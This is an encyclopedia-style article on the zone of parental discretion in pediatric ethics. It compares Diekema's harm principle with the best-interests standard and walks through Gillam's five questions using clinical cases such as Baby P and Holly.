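# The zone of parental discretion in pediatric ethics

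## Who decides about a child's medical treatment, and by what test

In pediatric ethics, the zone of parental discretion is the range of choices that parents may make for a child even though a better option exists, as long as the choice does not seriously harm the child. Parents normally decide about their child's treatment, but doctors sometimes think they have decided badly. Lynn Gillam and colleagues at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne developed the concept to help judge when a parental decision in such a dispute is bad enough to override.

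Most such disputes are undramatic. Suppose a child needs physiotherapy that includes painful stretching. The parents refuse the stretches because they find the sessions too distressing for the child, while the clinicians think the child will do better with the stretches. Writing in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, the zone's developers mention refusals of this kind, along with parents who decline a diagnostic test because they think it unnecessary and parents who want a less effective form of surgery because it avoids a blood transfusion.

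The physiotherapy dispute raises two questions that people easily confuse. The first is who decides whether the child has the stretches. The second is when someone else may overrule the parents, if the decision is theirs. Someone can believe that the parents should decide and still think that this refusal should be overruled. A doctor who proves that the stretches would be better for the child still has to prove that the hospital may impose them.

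### Why a child needs a proxy, and why it is usually the parents

Under American law, a doctor must get a patient's informed consent before treatment, and treating without it is battery. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, points out that patients who cannot decide for themselves keep the right to informed consent, and that a proxy, or surrogate, has to exercise it for them. The proxy for an adult who has lost the capacity to decide can follow wishes the adult expressed earlier. A young child has never had settled views about medical care, so the proxy must go by the child's welfare instead.

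The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave two reasons for making parents their children's proxies: parents know most about their child's good, and they care most about it. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, doubt both. They reply that knowing what a child likes and fears is different from knowing which medical procedure will work best, and that devotion can cloud judgment. Parents are still a reasonable default, since somebody has to decide and most parents try to choose well. But Buchanan and Brock thought that parents have no independent right to choose against the child's welfare, and that their claim to decide rests wholly on their tendency to decide in line with it. Letting parents choose something less than the best therefore needs a further argument.

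Parental consent is, strictly speaking, permission. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Consent by Proxy for Nonurgent Pediatric Care* (2017) repeats the Academy's earlier point that informed consent applies directly to children only in limited ways, because parents give "informed permission" instead. The Academy's technical report *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016) pairs this permission with the child's assent, or agreement, and gives the child's opinion more weight as the child matures.

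Parents rarely decide alone in everyday practice. *Competencies for Pediatric Shared Decision Making* (2026) describes shared decision-making as clinicians working with children and families towards decisions that reflect the family's values and preferences. The doctor explains the diagnosis, the options and their likely results, the parents explain what they know of the child and what matters to them, and together they settle on a plan. This is a good account of how people should reach a decision, but it offers little help when they try and cannot agree.

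### What doctors can do when agreement fails

Outside emergencies, a doctor who thinks the parents are wrong can either tolerate their decision while continuing to argue against it, or ask a child protection agency or a court to take over the decision, as Diekema explains in *When Parents and Providers Disagree*. Only the state can order parents to comply, and it usually acts on a claim of medical neglect. In what follows, overriding parents means treating a child, or declining to treat, against the parents' decision, with a court order where the law requires one.

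Diekema gives an example of how harsh state intervention can be. Taige Mueller was five weeks old and had a fever when her parents brought her to an emergency department. Her mother agreed to some tests but refused a spinal tap, antibiotics and a hospital stay. The hospital called child protective services, police restrained the mother while staff tested and treated the baby, and the parents later sued. Diekema thinks the staff judged the danger correctly, but he warns that state action damages the family's later dealings with medical professionals and that doctors should turn to it only after serious thought.

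Parents' requests for a treatment differ from refusals because a doctor who thinks the treatment inappropriate can decline without touching the child and so without calling on the state.

A disagreement about a child's treatment can go through several steps before it reaches a court. Archard and colleagues list mediation, a second opinion and the advice of a clinical ethics committee. The American Medical Association's *Pediatric decision-making* likewise directs doctors to an ethics committee or a similar body when a disagreement persists. In a clinical ethics consultation, ethicists and clinicians meet to advise the staff treating a patient. They help the two sides state their views, look for common ground and find a compromise if there is one.

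In consultations, ethicists also separate medical claims from moral ones. *New ethical guidance on pediatric decision making* describes a consultation about a child who might need a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for breathing. The ethicists reminded the clinicians that whether a life is worth living is a value judgment, which medical training does not settle. The child had the operation, and the hospital found the child a longer-term place while the family looked for stable housing. Such consultations are long established in the United States and Britain, but only a few large city hospitals in Australia offered them when the zone's developers wrote for The Conversation. The developers designed their tool partly for these meetings.

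### The best-interests standard

The usual test for consultants and judges is the best-interests standard, under which they look for the option that is best for the child overall. Buchanan and Brock defined it as acting "so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". In a passage that Diekema quotes, the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote that the decider should weigh the patient's interests in each available option, subtract the risks and costs, and choose the option with the highest net benefit. An interest here is something the child has a stake in, such as freedom from pain, a long life, close relationships or the chance to play.

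The best interests standard came into medicine from family law, where judges used it for adoption, foster care and custody after divorce. In international law, Article 3 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which *Telling is Caring* quotes, makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children.

Diekema argued in 2004 that the best-interest standard gives little help in the cases where people disagree. Hardly anyone doubts that a safe transfusion is best for a child whose life it would save, but the answer is less clear when parents refuse the repair of a cleft lip. Conflicting values make such disagreements harder to resolve. Jehovah's Witness parents who refuse a transfusion may sincerely believe that they are protecting their child from the loss of salvation. Both they and the doctors are already appealing to the child's best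 interests, so appealing to the standard again is unlikely to bring them together. Diekema added that doctors, ethicists and judges who appeal to the standard often loosen it considerably in practice, and that those who apply it literally will often call for state intervention where many people would think it inappropriate. American courts had mostly intervened when a child's life was in danger and had otherwise left parents considerable discretion.

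### Diekema's harm principle

Diekema proposed the harm principle in its place as the test for state intervention. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Diekema, who also drew on Joel Feinberg's later refinement of Mill, treated the child as the other person whom the parents' decision may harm. In his view, when parents refuse treatment, the doctor should ask whether their decision significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm compared with the other options. If it does not, the doctor should tolerate the decision.

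A yes to that question is not enough for intervention. Diekema set eight conditions, all of which must hold before doctors consider calling on the state:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so that someone must act at once to prevent it.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy.
5. The treatment does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its benefits outweigh its burdens by much more than is true of the parents' choice.
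6. No other option would prevent the harm while intruding less on the parents.
7. The state would intervene in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

A life-saving transfusion easily meets these conditions. The case of Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, illustrates the fifth. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40% chance of survival. Their refusal raised his risk of death from roughly 60% to 100%, which is a significant risk of serious harm. The Delaware Supreme Court still let them decide, because the treatment was itself toxic and life-threatening and would probably fail. Diekema accepted that people could disagree with how the court weighed these factors, but he valued that the judges had argued about harm to Colin and set aside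 his parents' religion.

Diekema conceded that "significant" and "serious" require judgment, much as "best" does. He objected to best interests as a threshold mainly because he thought it was the wrong standard for that purpose, not because it was vague.

### One refusal, two answers

Wilkinson and Nair (2015), in *Harm isn't all you need*, show that the two tests can lead to different decisions, even though a choice that seriously harms a child can hardly be the best one. As they state the tests, others should overrule parents under the first if the parents' decision would not maximally promote the child's well-being, and under the second, which is Diekema's, if it significantly increases the risk of serious harm.

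They then apply both rules to Jasmine, a newborn in a composite case drawn from Wilkinson's practice. Among other things, her parents declined the routine heel-prick test, which screens a small blood sample for rare but treatable disorders.

| | Best interests as the threshold | Harm as the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Whether another option is better for Jasmine | Whether the refusal significantly raises her risk of serious harm |
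| The heel-prick test | It costs her a moment's pain and might catch a serious illness, so having it is better | The disorders are serious but rare, so refusing it raises her risk very little |
| Result | Overrule the parents | Accept the refusal |

Wilkinson and Nair agree with the second column. They add that a court would almost certainly favour the test if nobody knew the parents' wishes, or if the parents disagreed with each other. Jasmine's medical interests would be the same in all these situations, but in the actual case her parents have already made a decision, and someone has to justify setting it aside.

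They also hold that every choice that crosses the harm threshold fails the best-interests test, but not the reverse. That is right as long as one counts harm net of benefit, because risky surgery can be the best option for a very sick child. The choices that fail only the best-interests test are the suboptimal ones, which are worse for the child than some other option but not seriously harmful.

### A guide for parents or a trigger for overruling them

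Parents can use the best interests standard to guide their decisions about a child's treatment, and a judge can use it as grounds for overruling them when their decision falls short of the best. Buchanan and Brock had already distinguished these uses, calling the first a guidance principle and the second an intervention principle. Much of the later dispute arises because some writers attack the standard in one role while their opponents defend it in the other.

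Diekema does not object to the best-interests standard as a guide. He thinks doctors should recommend what is best for the child and parents should aim for it, and he would also use the standard when parents cannot decide or disagree with each other. Wilkinson and Nair agree, and say that Jasmine's doctor should keep trying to persuade her parents to allow the heel-prick test but should not force it on them.

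Some defenders of the best-interests standard are closer to Diekema than their vocabulary suggests. Loretta Kopelman, one of its leading advocates, requires the state to prove serious harm, or the danger of it, before it overrides parents. The court considers best interests only after that, to decide what should happen to the child. She also denies that the standard ever demanded what is literally best. Diekema answers that a standard so relaxed is no longer a best-interests standard, and at that point they disagree largely about what to call it.

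Other disagreements are more substantive. Pope (2011), in *The Best Interest Standard*, maintains that best interests can both guide parents and limit their decisions, and that the harm principle would be a worse limit. Saunders (2020) accepts that the threshold for intervention in practice is more permissive than the child's literal best interests, but he rejects Diekema's replacement, which he wants kept distinct from Mill's principle. Some guidelines and courts do use best interests itself as the threshold. *Legal and Ethical Issues in Periviable Decision-Making in the Current Moment*, on infants born at the edge of viability, reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics lets clinicians seek a court's help when parents' decisions seem inconsistent with the infant's best interests. English courts also decide treatment disputes on best interests, without first requiring proof of significant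 harm.

Ethicists have also proposed tests other than harm and best interests. McDougall and Notini (2014), in *Overriding parents' medical decisions for their children*, reviewed 72 publications and found nine ethical frameworks for deciding when health professionals may override parents, some based on the child's basic needs and others on whether the parents had reasoned responsibly. They still saw substantial agreement among ethicists that harm should set the threshold for state intervention. *Pediatric decision making* (Salter, Hester and colleagues, 2023) sets out six joint recommendations for clinicians and parents, which resulted from a later symposium whose participants included Diekema, Kopelman and Pope. Salter (2026) describes the recommendations as a group of related principles to be used together in place of any single standard.

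McDougall and Notini found much less agreement about what doctors should do below the threshold. They admitted that they had used the word "overriding" for questioning parents, pressing them to change their minds and calling in the state, which are very different actions. They left open how hard a doctor may push, and when the doctor should stop, if the parents' choice is clearly worse for the child than another but threatens no serious and imminent harm. Jasmine's doctor faces this question over the heel-prick test.

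## What the zone of parental discretion is and how it is applied

The zone of parental discretion covers the choices that Diekema thinks doctors should tolerate, such as the refusal of Jasmine's heel-prick test. Gillam named this zone and worked out questions for deciding whether a choice belongs in it. She added a check for choices that turn out to be harmful, because a fight with the parents can hurt the child more than the choice itself would.

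### How the idea arose

Gillam, who trained as a philosopher, has done ethics consultations at the Royal Children's Hospital since 2005. Only staff can request one. For a major case, her service brings together doctors, nurses, allied health professionals and ethicists from a panel of about 50 people, usually within 24 hours. Disagreement between the treating team and the parents was among the most common reasons for referral, according to a hospital notice about one of her talks.

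Gillam said in the Pediatric Ethics Podcast's *Zone of Parental Discretion* that these meetings typically began with the question of what was in the child's best interests. In quite a number of cases, the discussion then went "round and round in circles" because some considerations seemed simply subjective, the medical outcome was too uncertain, or the parents valued different things from the doctors. Over two or three years, the group noticed that it was much easier to decide whether the parents' choice would harm the child.

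Gillam's standard example is a child in intensive care with severe brain damage, who cannot come off the ventilator and probably has no conscious awareness. The doctors think the child will not recover and want to stop ventilation so that the child can die peacefully, but the parents strongly oppose this. If the group judges the case by best interests, it has to decide whether dying would be better for this child than staying alive, and Gillam found it hard to be sure of that. Judging it by harm means deciding whether continued ventilation is hurting the child. The child is sedated and shows no sign of suffering, so the group could be more confident that it is not.

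The harm question is easier because people who rank the options differently can still agree that none of them is bad enough to forbid. In his review of *When Doctors and Parents Disagree*, the barrister Scott Aspinall (2016) compares this to how a court decides whether to grant an interlocutory injunction, a temporary order made before a full hearing. The judge works through a series of questions towards one of several good enough outcomes, rather than looking for the best one.

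Gillam was describing her own experience, though, and a question is not necessarily better because it is easier. Alderson (2017) objects in *Children's consent and the zone of parental discretion* that Gillam and her colleagues offer no evidence that their method improves outcomes for families.

Gillam first published the idea in the *Monash Bioethics Review* in 2010. In *The zone of parental discretion* (2016), she presented it as a step-by-step way to apply Diekema's harm principle. She meant it for every disagreement between parents and doctors about a child's treatment, including when parents request something the doctors do not recommend. Gillam, McDougall and Delany applied the tool to cases from hospital practice in *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* (2016). Alderson counted 17 contributors and 26 hard cases in the book, with patients from newborns to 17-year-olds.

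### The definition and the diagram

Eleanor Stewart, an ethicist at the Canadian provider Covenant Health, reproduces the book's main formulations in a set of teaching slides, *Navigating the Zone of Parental Discretion*. She quotes the book's description of the zone as an "ethically protected space" for parents' decisions. A suboptimal choice falls in the zone as long as it is not likely to cause the child significant harm.

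The definition depends on three ethical claims, which Stewart also lists: parents have a right to make medical decisions for their children according to their own ideas of a good life, they have no moral duty to maximize their child's well-being, and their authority ends where their decision is likely to cause the child significant harm. The first two claims need arguments of their own, and someone who rejects either will see no reason to protect a suboptimal choice.

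The book illustrates the zone with three concentric circles, which Alderson describes and criticizes. The child's best interests are at the centre, the zone of parental discretion surrounds them, and the outermost ring is possible harm to the child, where clinicians might override the parents. The further a choice lies from the centre, the worse it is for the child. The line between the zone and the outermost ring is the harm edge.

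Gillam has also described the zone as a vertical scale, with the best decision for the child at the top and harmful decisions below the bottom edge. The scale includes the best decision in the zone, whereas the circles put it in a separate region. This difference has no practical effect, because parents who choose what is best for their child don't need the zone to protect their decision.

The zone of parental discretion ends at probable harm rather than possible harm. Almost any medical decision could harm a child, so a zone that ended at possible harm would contain hardly any decisions. In a review of *When doctors and parents disagree*, Thompson (2017) quotes the book's question as whether the parents' decision will cause "probable harm to the child".

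### The five questions

To find out where a choice lies, the people at a consultation work through five questions, which Stewart gives in two stages. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. What do the parents want, or what have they decided?
2. How would it affect the child if the staff went along with that decision?
3. Are those effects bad enough to count as probable significant harm?
4. How would it affect the child if the staff resisted or overrode the parents, or tried to?
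5. If that would also be bad for the child, would it do more harm than the parents' decision?

Stewart and Aspinall both discuss a case from the book that shows why the early questions take effort to answer. Holly has cerebral palsy and severe developmental delays, and she swallows so poorly that she coughs and chokes when she eats. Her weight is far below the third percentile, so nearly all children her age weigh more. The doctors recommend a gastrostomy, a feeding tube that goes through the wall of the abdomen into the stomach. Her parents refuse any kind of feeding tube because they fear she will grow too heavy for them to care for at home, and they don't want to take away her pleasure in eating.

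Holly's parents want her to eat, though their position could easily be recorded as a refusal of nutrition. Their main worry is lifting her, and a doctor who knows this can talk about hoists and home help. Stewart notes that the parents' wishes are not always clear and that the staff must clarify them before going further.

Without the tube, Holly remains badly undernourished and struggles at meals, but she still lives with her parents and siblings and enjoys food. Aspinall adds that she seemed happy and giggly when the doctors saw her. With the tube, she would be better fed, but she would face the risks of the procedure and might eventually have to live elsewhere. Whether the refusal is a probable significant harm depends on how badly undernutrition will affect her and how likely she would be to lose her home with the tube. Aspinall does not decide this, but his summary makes clear that the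 staff must compare the refusal with what would happen if she had the tube. Ethicists disagree, however, about the right baseline for harm.

If the staff conclude that the refusal is not significantly harmful, they can accept it. Otherwise they consider the effects of resisting the refusal or trying to override it, whether or not they succeed. Going to court over the tube could damage the parents' trust in the hospital on which Holly depends, even if the judge sides with the parents.

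### Two tests before overriding

The five questions form two tests, and overriding a parental decision must pass both. The first three questions make up the harm test, and the last two the overriding test. The notation below is a reconstruction, not Gillam's own.

Let V be an estimate of how well things will go for the child overall, with the chances of good and bad outcomes already counted in. Three such estimates matter:

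- V(P): the staff go along with the parents' decision.
- V(R): the child has the recommended treatment and the parents cooperate.
- V(O): the staff set out to override the parents, and may or may not succeed.

The harm of the parents' decision is how far it falls short of the recommended treatment, and the harm of overriding is how far imposed treatment falls short of the same treatment with willing parents:

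H(P) = V(R) − V(P)

H(O) = V(R) − V(O)

With T as the harm threshold, overriding is permissible only if both of these hold:

Harm test: H(P) ≥ T

Overriding test: H(O) ≤ H(P)

V(R) cancels out of the overriding test, leaving V(O) ≥ V(P). This means the child must do at least as well after an attempt to override the parents as under the parents' choice.

The invented numbers in the table show how the tests combine. Each case has V(R) = 80 and T = 30.

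| Parents' decision | V(P) | V(O) | H(P) | H(O) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a slightly better therapy | 70 | 60 | 10 | 20 | In the zone, so accept it |
| Refusing a life-saving transfusion | 10 | 70 | 70 | 10 | Override |
| Refusing a treatment that needs years of help at home | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Outside the zone, but do not override |
| Refusing the same treatment, with good outside help available | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 | Override |

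In the third row, the parents' decision is harmful enough to fall outside the zone, but staff should still not override it because imposing the treatment would be worse for the child. Some summaries of the tool miss this. In *Where angels fear to tread*, Pickering (2016) tells neonatal nurses that parents' decisions stand only if they fall within the zone, although he also lists the questions about overriding. It is clearer to define the zone's boundary by the harm test alone and treat the overriding test as a further condition.

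That further condition is also the tool's main difference from Diekema's list. His conditions cover the dangers and burdens of the treatment, but do not separately list the harm the dispute does to the child. When staff apply the overriding test, they should count only the harm that the dispute adds. The pain of an operation is already part of V(R), and counting it again as a harm of overriding would lead them to find overriding unjustified too often.

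### When the parents are unwilling

Parents' unwillingness can change how well a treatment works, and Gillam gave this considerable weight when she applied the tool. Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Decision‐making at the borderline of viability*, discuss a woman who went into labour at 23 weeks. She and her husband wanted no resuscitation if the baby was born then. The doctors stopped the labour, but it began again at 24 weeks, and after more discussion the parents agreed to intensive care. The baby survived. The senior neonatologist later said that he would have overruled the parents if they had continued to refuse.

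Gillam considers whether he would have been right. With palliative care the baby would almost certainly die soon, in his parents' arms and without suffering. With intensive care he would go through many invasive procedures and might then die anyway, survive with disabilities or go home with few problems. Gillam adds that the parents, who in this comparison oppose the treatment, would have to care for him through months in hospital, and perhaps a life with serious disability, while believing he should have had palliative care.

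She therefore compares "palliative care with parents 'on-board', and intensive care with parents not on-board". The neonatologist had suggested adoption, but Gillam replies that the parents might not agree to it, and that foster care could mean a series of short placements with strangers and the loss of contact with siblings. She also considers starting intensive care for a limited time to see how the baby does. This is ethically possible, since in her view stopping treatment is equivalent to never starting it. But the baby would still bear the burdens of intensive care during that time, and parents and staff may find it harder to stop treatment than to withhold it.

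Finally, she asks whether anyone can be sure enough that the parents' decision is bad enough to justify overriding it. She concludes that no one can, given the limited information in the case.

In the notation above, Gillam's comparison is closer to a single test, V(O) − V(P) ≥ T, which requires imposed treatment to be better than the parents' choice by at least the full threshold. This is stricter than applying the two tests separately. In the last row of the table, overriding the parents passes both tests but leaves the child only 10 points better off. The threshold is 30, so under the single test the staff would accept the refusal.

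Under the single comparison, parents would gain latitude by resisting treatment. The more they resist, the worse imposed treatment is likely to go, and the less harmful their refusal looks in comparison. With two tests, their resistance does not affect whether their choice is judged harmful. It protects the choice only when overriding them would leave the child worse off. Using two tests therefore seems better.

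The overriding test matters most for treatments that depend on years of help from the family. In *Hearing Parents' Voices*, Bradfield (2021) applies the zone of parental discretion to parents who refuse a cochlear implant, a device that sends sound signals to the auditory nerve of a profoundly deaf child. He accepts that implants on balance improve children's well-being and widen their options later in life, and that children do best if they receive them before 18 months. He finds it unclear whether refusal is harmful enough to justify overriding the parents, since sign language, a supportive Deaf community and assistive technology make up for some of what the child loses.

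Bradfield's deciding reason is that forcing the operation could do far more damage than the parents' refusal. An implant needs long rehabilitation, and if the parents are not committed to it, the child may end up with neither spoken nor sign language. Deaf parents may also feel estranged from a child whom the state has given hearing against their wishes. Bradfield bases his conclusion on how much implants depend on aftercare, not on a study of children who received them against their parents' wishes, so it is only as strong as the assumption that such parents would not come to accept the implant after the operation.

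### Baby P

Pickering gave the neonatal nurses a harder case, adapted from the opening page of the 2016 book. Baby P, born at 26 weeks, is ten days old and in intensive care. He has hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is too small to pump enough blood to the body. The usual treatment is a series of operations over several years. He will probably die within a month without the first operation, but with surgery he has a reasonable chance of living into adulthood. Nobody yet knows what problems his premature birth will cause.

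The doctors think surgery will be hard on him in the short term but good for him in the long run. His parents refuse it because they regard his heart condition as natural, and their sect, which Pickering made up, holds that whatever is natural is good.

The staff still have to establish how far the parents' refusal extends, even though it seems clear. The parents may be refusing every operation, or only the first one while their son is so small. They may accept intensive care in the meantime or want to take him home. The extent of their refusal also depends on whether they understand that he will probably die within weeks. Their beliefs about nature explain the refusal but don't affect how much it would harm him.

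If the staff accept the refusal, Baby P will probably live for a few weeks, without operations and with his parents beside him. The quality of those weeks depends on his palliative care. He loses the chance of growing up, and the value of that chance depends on his prospects. These should be judged by the survival figures for very premature babies with his condition, which may be much worse than those for full-term babies.

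The hardest question is whether this is probable significant harm. Death is clearly probable without surgery, so the answer depends on what surgery offers him. The refusal would clearly fall outside the zone if most babies like him reached adulthood in reasonable health after surgery, but it could fall inside if most died after several operations or survived with severe disabilities.

Doctors have treated the choice as the parents' own. *Parental Refusal of Surgery in an Infant With Tricuspid Atresia*, which concerns another serious heart defect, reports that one institution's standard practice for babies with hypoplastic left heart syndrome was to let parents choose between surgery and end-of-life care. Another reason not to answer yes too quickly is that Gillam would have accepted the refusal for the 24-week baby, even though Wilkinson estimated in the same article that about 53% of such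 babies survive without severe disability if they receive intensive care. *The Extremely Preterm Infant* mentions a related suggestion that the zone widens as the prognosis becomes less certain. On the facts Pickering gives, "a reasonable chance" of adulthood makes a yes somewhat easier to defend than a no, but a poor report on Baby P's brain or lungs could reverse that.

If the staff seek a court order, the effects on Baby P depend on how his parents respond. He will need repeated operations and years of follow-up, and someone has to take him to appointments and watch him for signs of trouble at home. Parents who stop opposing treatment after losing in court may do all this well. If they don't, he may need foster parents who can manage a serious heart condition. The court might also refuse the order, in which case the legal dispute would have taken up part of a very short life.

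The overriding test is whether overriding the parents would do more harm than their refusal. The refusal leads to Baby P's death within about a month, so overriding it would do more harm only if it left him worse off than that. A strained family or a change of carers would rarely do so. Surgery that probably led to a short and painful life might, but then the refusal would hardly have counted as a probable significant harm in the first place. The overriding test therefore makes little difference for Baby P. If the staff conclude that his parents' refusal is a probable significant harm, they have good grounds for going to court.

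The answers can also change as the child's condition changes. The Conversation reported the case of Oshin, a boy in Western Australia whose parents wanted him to have only palliative care. The Family Court ordered chemotherapy in March 2016, but after two more court cases it supported the palliative approach because his chance of a cure had fallen. Staff who use the five questions have to return to them when the prognosis changes, which could be within days for a baby as sick as Baby P.

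### What lies outside the five questions

The five questions are meant to be used after the staff have talked with the parents. Pickering presents the tool as one for disagreements that the two sides could not resolve. Gillam and her co-authors say that clinicians should first make sure the parents understand the child's condition and prognosis, correct any misunderstandings and discuss their fears and past experiences. These conversations sometimes end the disagreement, as they did for the couple at 24 weeks. A doctor who takes the questions to a consultation before talking with the parents may be judging a decision that they would have changed.

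The parents of the ventilated child may want months of intensive care that do not hurt the child, and their wish can be in the zone even though another child needs the bed. Gillam holds that if resources really are scarce, fair allocation outweighs both the child's best interests and respect for the parents' decision. A hospital can then refuse, but it must give scarcity as its reason, not harm to the child. She could not recall a case in which her service had explicitly advised ending a child's intensive care because resources were scarce.

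*Settling for second best* (Nair, Savulescu and colleagues, 2017) also separates the question of whether parents may choose a drug that works less well for their child from the question of whether they may choose one that costs a public health system more. An equally effective but much more expensive drug is no worse for the child, so the five questions give no reason to refuse it.

Other gaps are harder to fill. The questions don't mention the child's own wishes, though the University of Melbourne notes that staff can use the tool alongside an Australian charter of young people's rights in healthcare. The questions also don't cover a series of decisions. *What's in It for the Kid?*, which discusses children with severe neurological impairment, points out that one suboptimal decision may have no measurable effect while several may. Parents who skip any single physiotherapy session stay in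 the zone, but a child who misses a year of sessions could be seriously worse off. Staff can address this by asking about the pattern of decisions instead of the latest one.

Sometimes every option is dangerous. *As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)* describes Gracie, who could not live without a ventilator and had sudden, life-threatening drops in oxygen even on it. If any significant risk of harm put a choice outside the zone, her parents would have no options left. Comparing each choice with the alternatives avoids this, because a risky choice that is no worse than the others does not set back her interests.

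The tool also leaves its users to decide which effects to look for and how much weight each deserves. In *When parents refuse*, Winters argues that staff need more concrete steps for complex and uncertain refusals than the harm principle and the zone provide. She proposes that staff first identify the kind of disagreement and then work through checklists of the main elements of both frameworks.

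## Why parents should be allowed a choice that is not the best one

The harm test rules out choices that are too bad to accept, but it doesn't settle who chooses among the rest. Suppose the doctors prefer one treatment and the parents another, and both sides agree that neither would seriously harm the child. Archard and colleagues point out that the parents' choice prevails only if there is also a presumption in their favour, which can be overridden only by a strong enough reason. A hospital could use the same harm threshold with a presumption in favour of the doctors, and the child would then receive the treatment the doctors prefer.

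Supporters of a harm threshold have often treated the presumption in favour of parents as obvious. Gillam called the parents' right to decide by their own conception of the good life "widely recognised". Auckland and Goold (2019), in *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms*, argue that authority over a child's medical care should start with the parents. They take international attention to recent court cases as a sign that many people disagree with English law. Archard and colleagues reply that a view's popularity does not make it right.

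McDougall (2015), in *Indeterminacy and the normative basis of the harm threshold*, argues that the harm threshold is defensible despite the complaint that harm is vague, because strong moral arguments support it. Birchley (2016), in *The harm threshold and parents’ obligation to benefit their children*, replies that only one of the writers McDougall cites, the bioethicist Lainie Ross, gives a purely moral argument for parental rights, while the others rely on factual claims, such as that parents know their child or will bear the burdens of the decision.

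The zone of parental discretion protects suboptimal choices, including some that the parents themselves might admit are second best. It therefore requires a stronger presumption in parents' favor than one that lets them choose only when nobody can tell which option is better for the child.

### Liberty over someone else's life

Archard and colleagues argue that a competent adult's freedom to refuse helpful treatment does not extend to parents' decisions for a child, because personal autonomy is a right to choose about one's own life, and the child's life is someone else's. They quote Mill, who complained that people resented any legal limit on a father's control so much that one might think his children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". Mill concluded from this resentment that most people value liberty less than power.

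That remark is awkward for Diekema, who cited Mill in support of his harm principle. Bester, in *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard*, finds serious defects in using Mill's principle for children's medical decisions. Archard and colleagues report one of them as a "category mistake", because Mill was writing about the state and the individual, while parents, doctors and a child stand in a different kind of relationship. An adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion risks his own life, but his liberty over himself gives him no claim to risk his daughter's by refusing one for her.

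Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need?*, also suspects a misuse of Mill. He adds that this kind of parental liberty conflicts with the child's own rights, such as the right to an open future, that is, to reach adulthood with important choices still to make. The idea of this right comes from Feinberg, and Diekema had used Feinberg's refinement of Mill.

Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, defends part of what Diekema took from Mill, namely that Mill's limit on state coercion still applies when the person at risk is a child. If parents have no duty to do the very best for their child, a merely suboptimal choice is not a harm in Mill's sense, and the state must not interfere. But Mill also counted a failure to do one's duty to a child as a harm, so someone who thinks parents owe their child the best can use his principle to conclude that the state may intervene.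 The principle alone cannot justify a presumption in favor of parents, because what it permits depends on what parents owe their children.

Diekema had other reasons for the presumption that don't depend on Mill. Most parents understand their child's needs and care about them, and they are often best placed to weigh the competing interests of family members. He also thought parents should be free to raise children by their own values, and that families need some freedom from intrusion to flourish.

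### What parents know and how much they care

According to the argument from knowledge and concern, whoever is most likely to choose well for the child should decide, and this is usually the parents, since they know the child best and care the most. Wilkinson (2019), in *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making*, describes this knowledge more specifically, saying that parents may be better than health professionals at judging the child's quality of life and predicting how the child will cope with treatment. In the physiotherapy dispute, for example, the parents may know that their child dreads each session for days beforehand.

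This knowledge is useful, but it is only part of what the decision requires. In *Parental discretion*, Hain argues that doctors are qualified to evaluate some of the child's interests and parents are best placed to evaluate others. On his account, each needs the other's evidence, which is a reason to consult the parents but not by itself a reason to let them decide.

Archard and colleagues add that knowing what makes a child happy is factual knowledge, whereas deciding what ought to happen is a value judgment. They also say that parents can choose badly out of sincere concern, for example by keeping a child on an extreme and rigid vegan diet. They quote the judge's warning in the case of Isaiah Haastrup, a baby on life support, that "the flattering voice of hope" can amplify parents' love and devotion when they make decisions.

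Bridgeman (2024), in *Rights of the Child or Parental Authority in Children's Medical Treatment Cases?*, reports that parents' lawyers lost recent appeals based on the claim that parents know their child best, but that their arguments inspired provisions in Bills before Parliament.

Even if parents did know and care the most about their child, this would only be a reason to expect them to choose well for the child. That reason no longer applies when their choice is clearly worse than an alternative. Buchanan and Brock, who gave parents no independent right to decide, accepted this consequence.

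A less direct version of the argument is stronger. Archard and colleagues distinguish the claim that parents are the best choosers from the claim that the law should treat them as if they were. The second can be true even if the first is false, since officials who inspected every parental decision would also make mistakes. Auckland and Goold come close to this version when they rest their analysis largely on a presumption that parents are engaged and loving, which they consider true often enough to support a general rule. Such a rule will protect some bad choices. Archard and colleagues reply that the rule must give way where parents are not best placed to choose, and they think medical decisions are an obvious example.

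### Interests that parents and siblings have of their own

The best choice for one child can burden the rest of the family. Wilkinson notes that parents with several children cannot maximize each child's interests, and that the optimal choice for a child may require very large sacrifices from the parents. The decision is also likely to affect the parents more than anyone except the child.

Ross turned this into a principle she calls constrained parental autonomy. As Diekema summarizes it, parents may trade a child's best interests for the interests of the family as long as they meet each child's basic needs. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and they must provide the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities that the child needs to become an autonomous adult. The argument depends only on the premises that other family members' interests count and that the child's claim on the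 family has a limit once those basic needs are met. Unlike the earlier arguments, it can justify a choice the parents know is worse for the child.

Holly's parents have an interest of this kind. They refused her feeding tube partly because they feared she would become too heavy to lift. Under Ross's principle, their exhaustion is a legitimate consideration, but it is not enough to justify the refusal because adequate food is a basic need.

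The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift put a tighter limit on what parents can claim for themselves. In the passage that Archard and colleagues quote, Brighouse and Swift justify parents' rights by the child's interests, so parents have a right over a child only if their having it is good for the child. Adults have an interest in being parents, but it is an interest in playing a fiduciary role, which means acting on another person's behalf and for that person's good, as a trustee does. Archard and colleagues conclude that parents have an interest in choosing for their child only insofar as they choose what is best.

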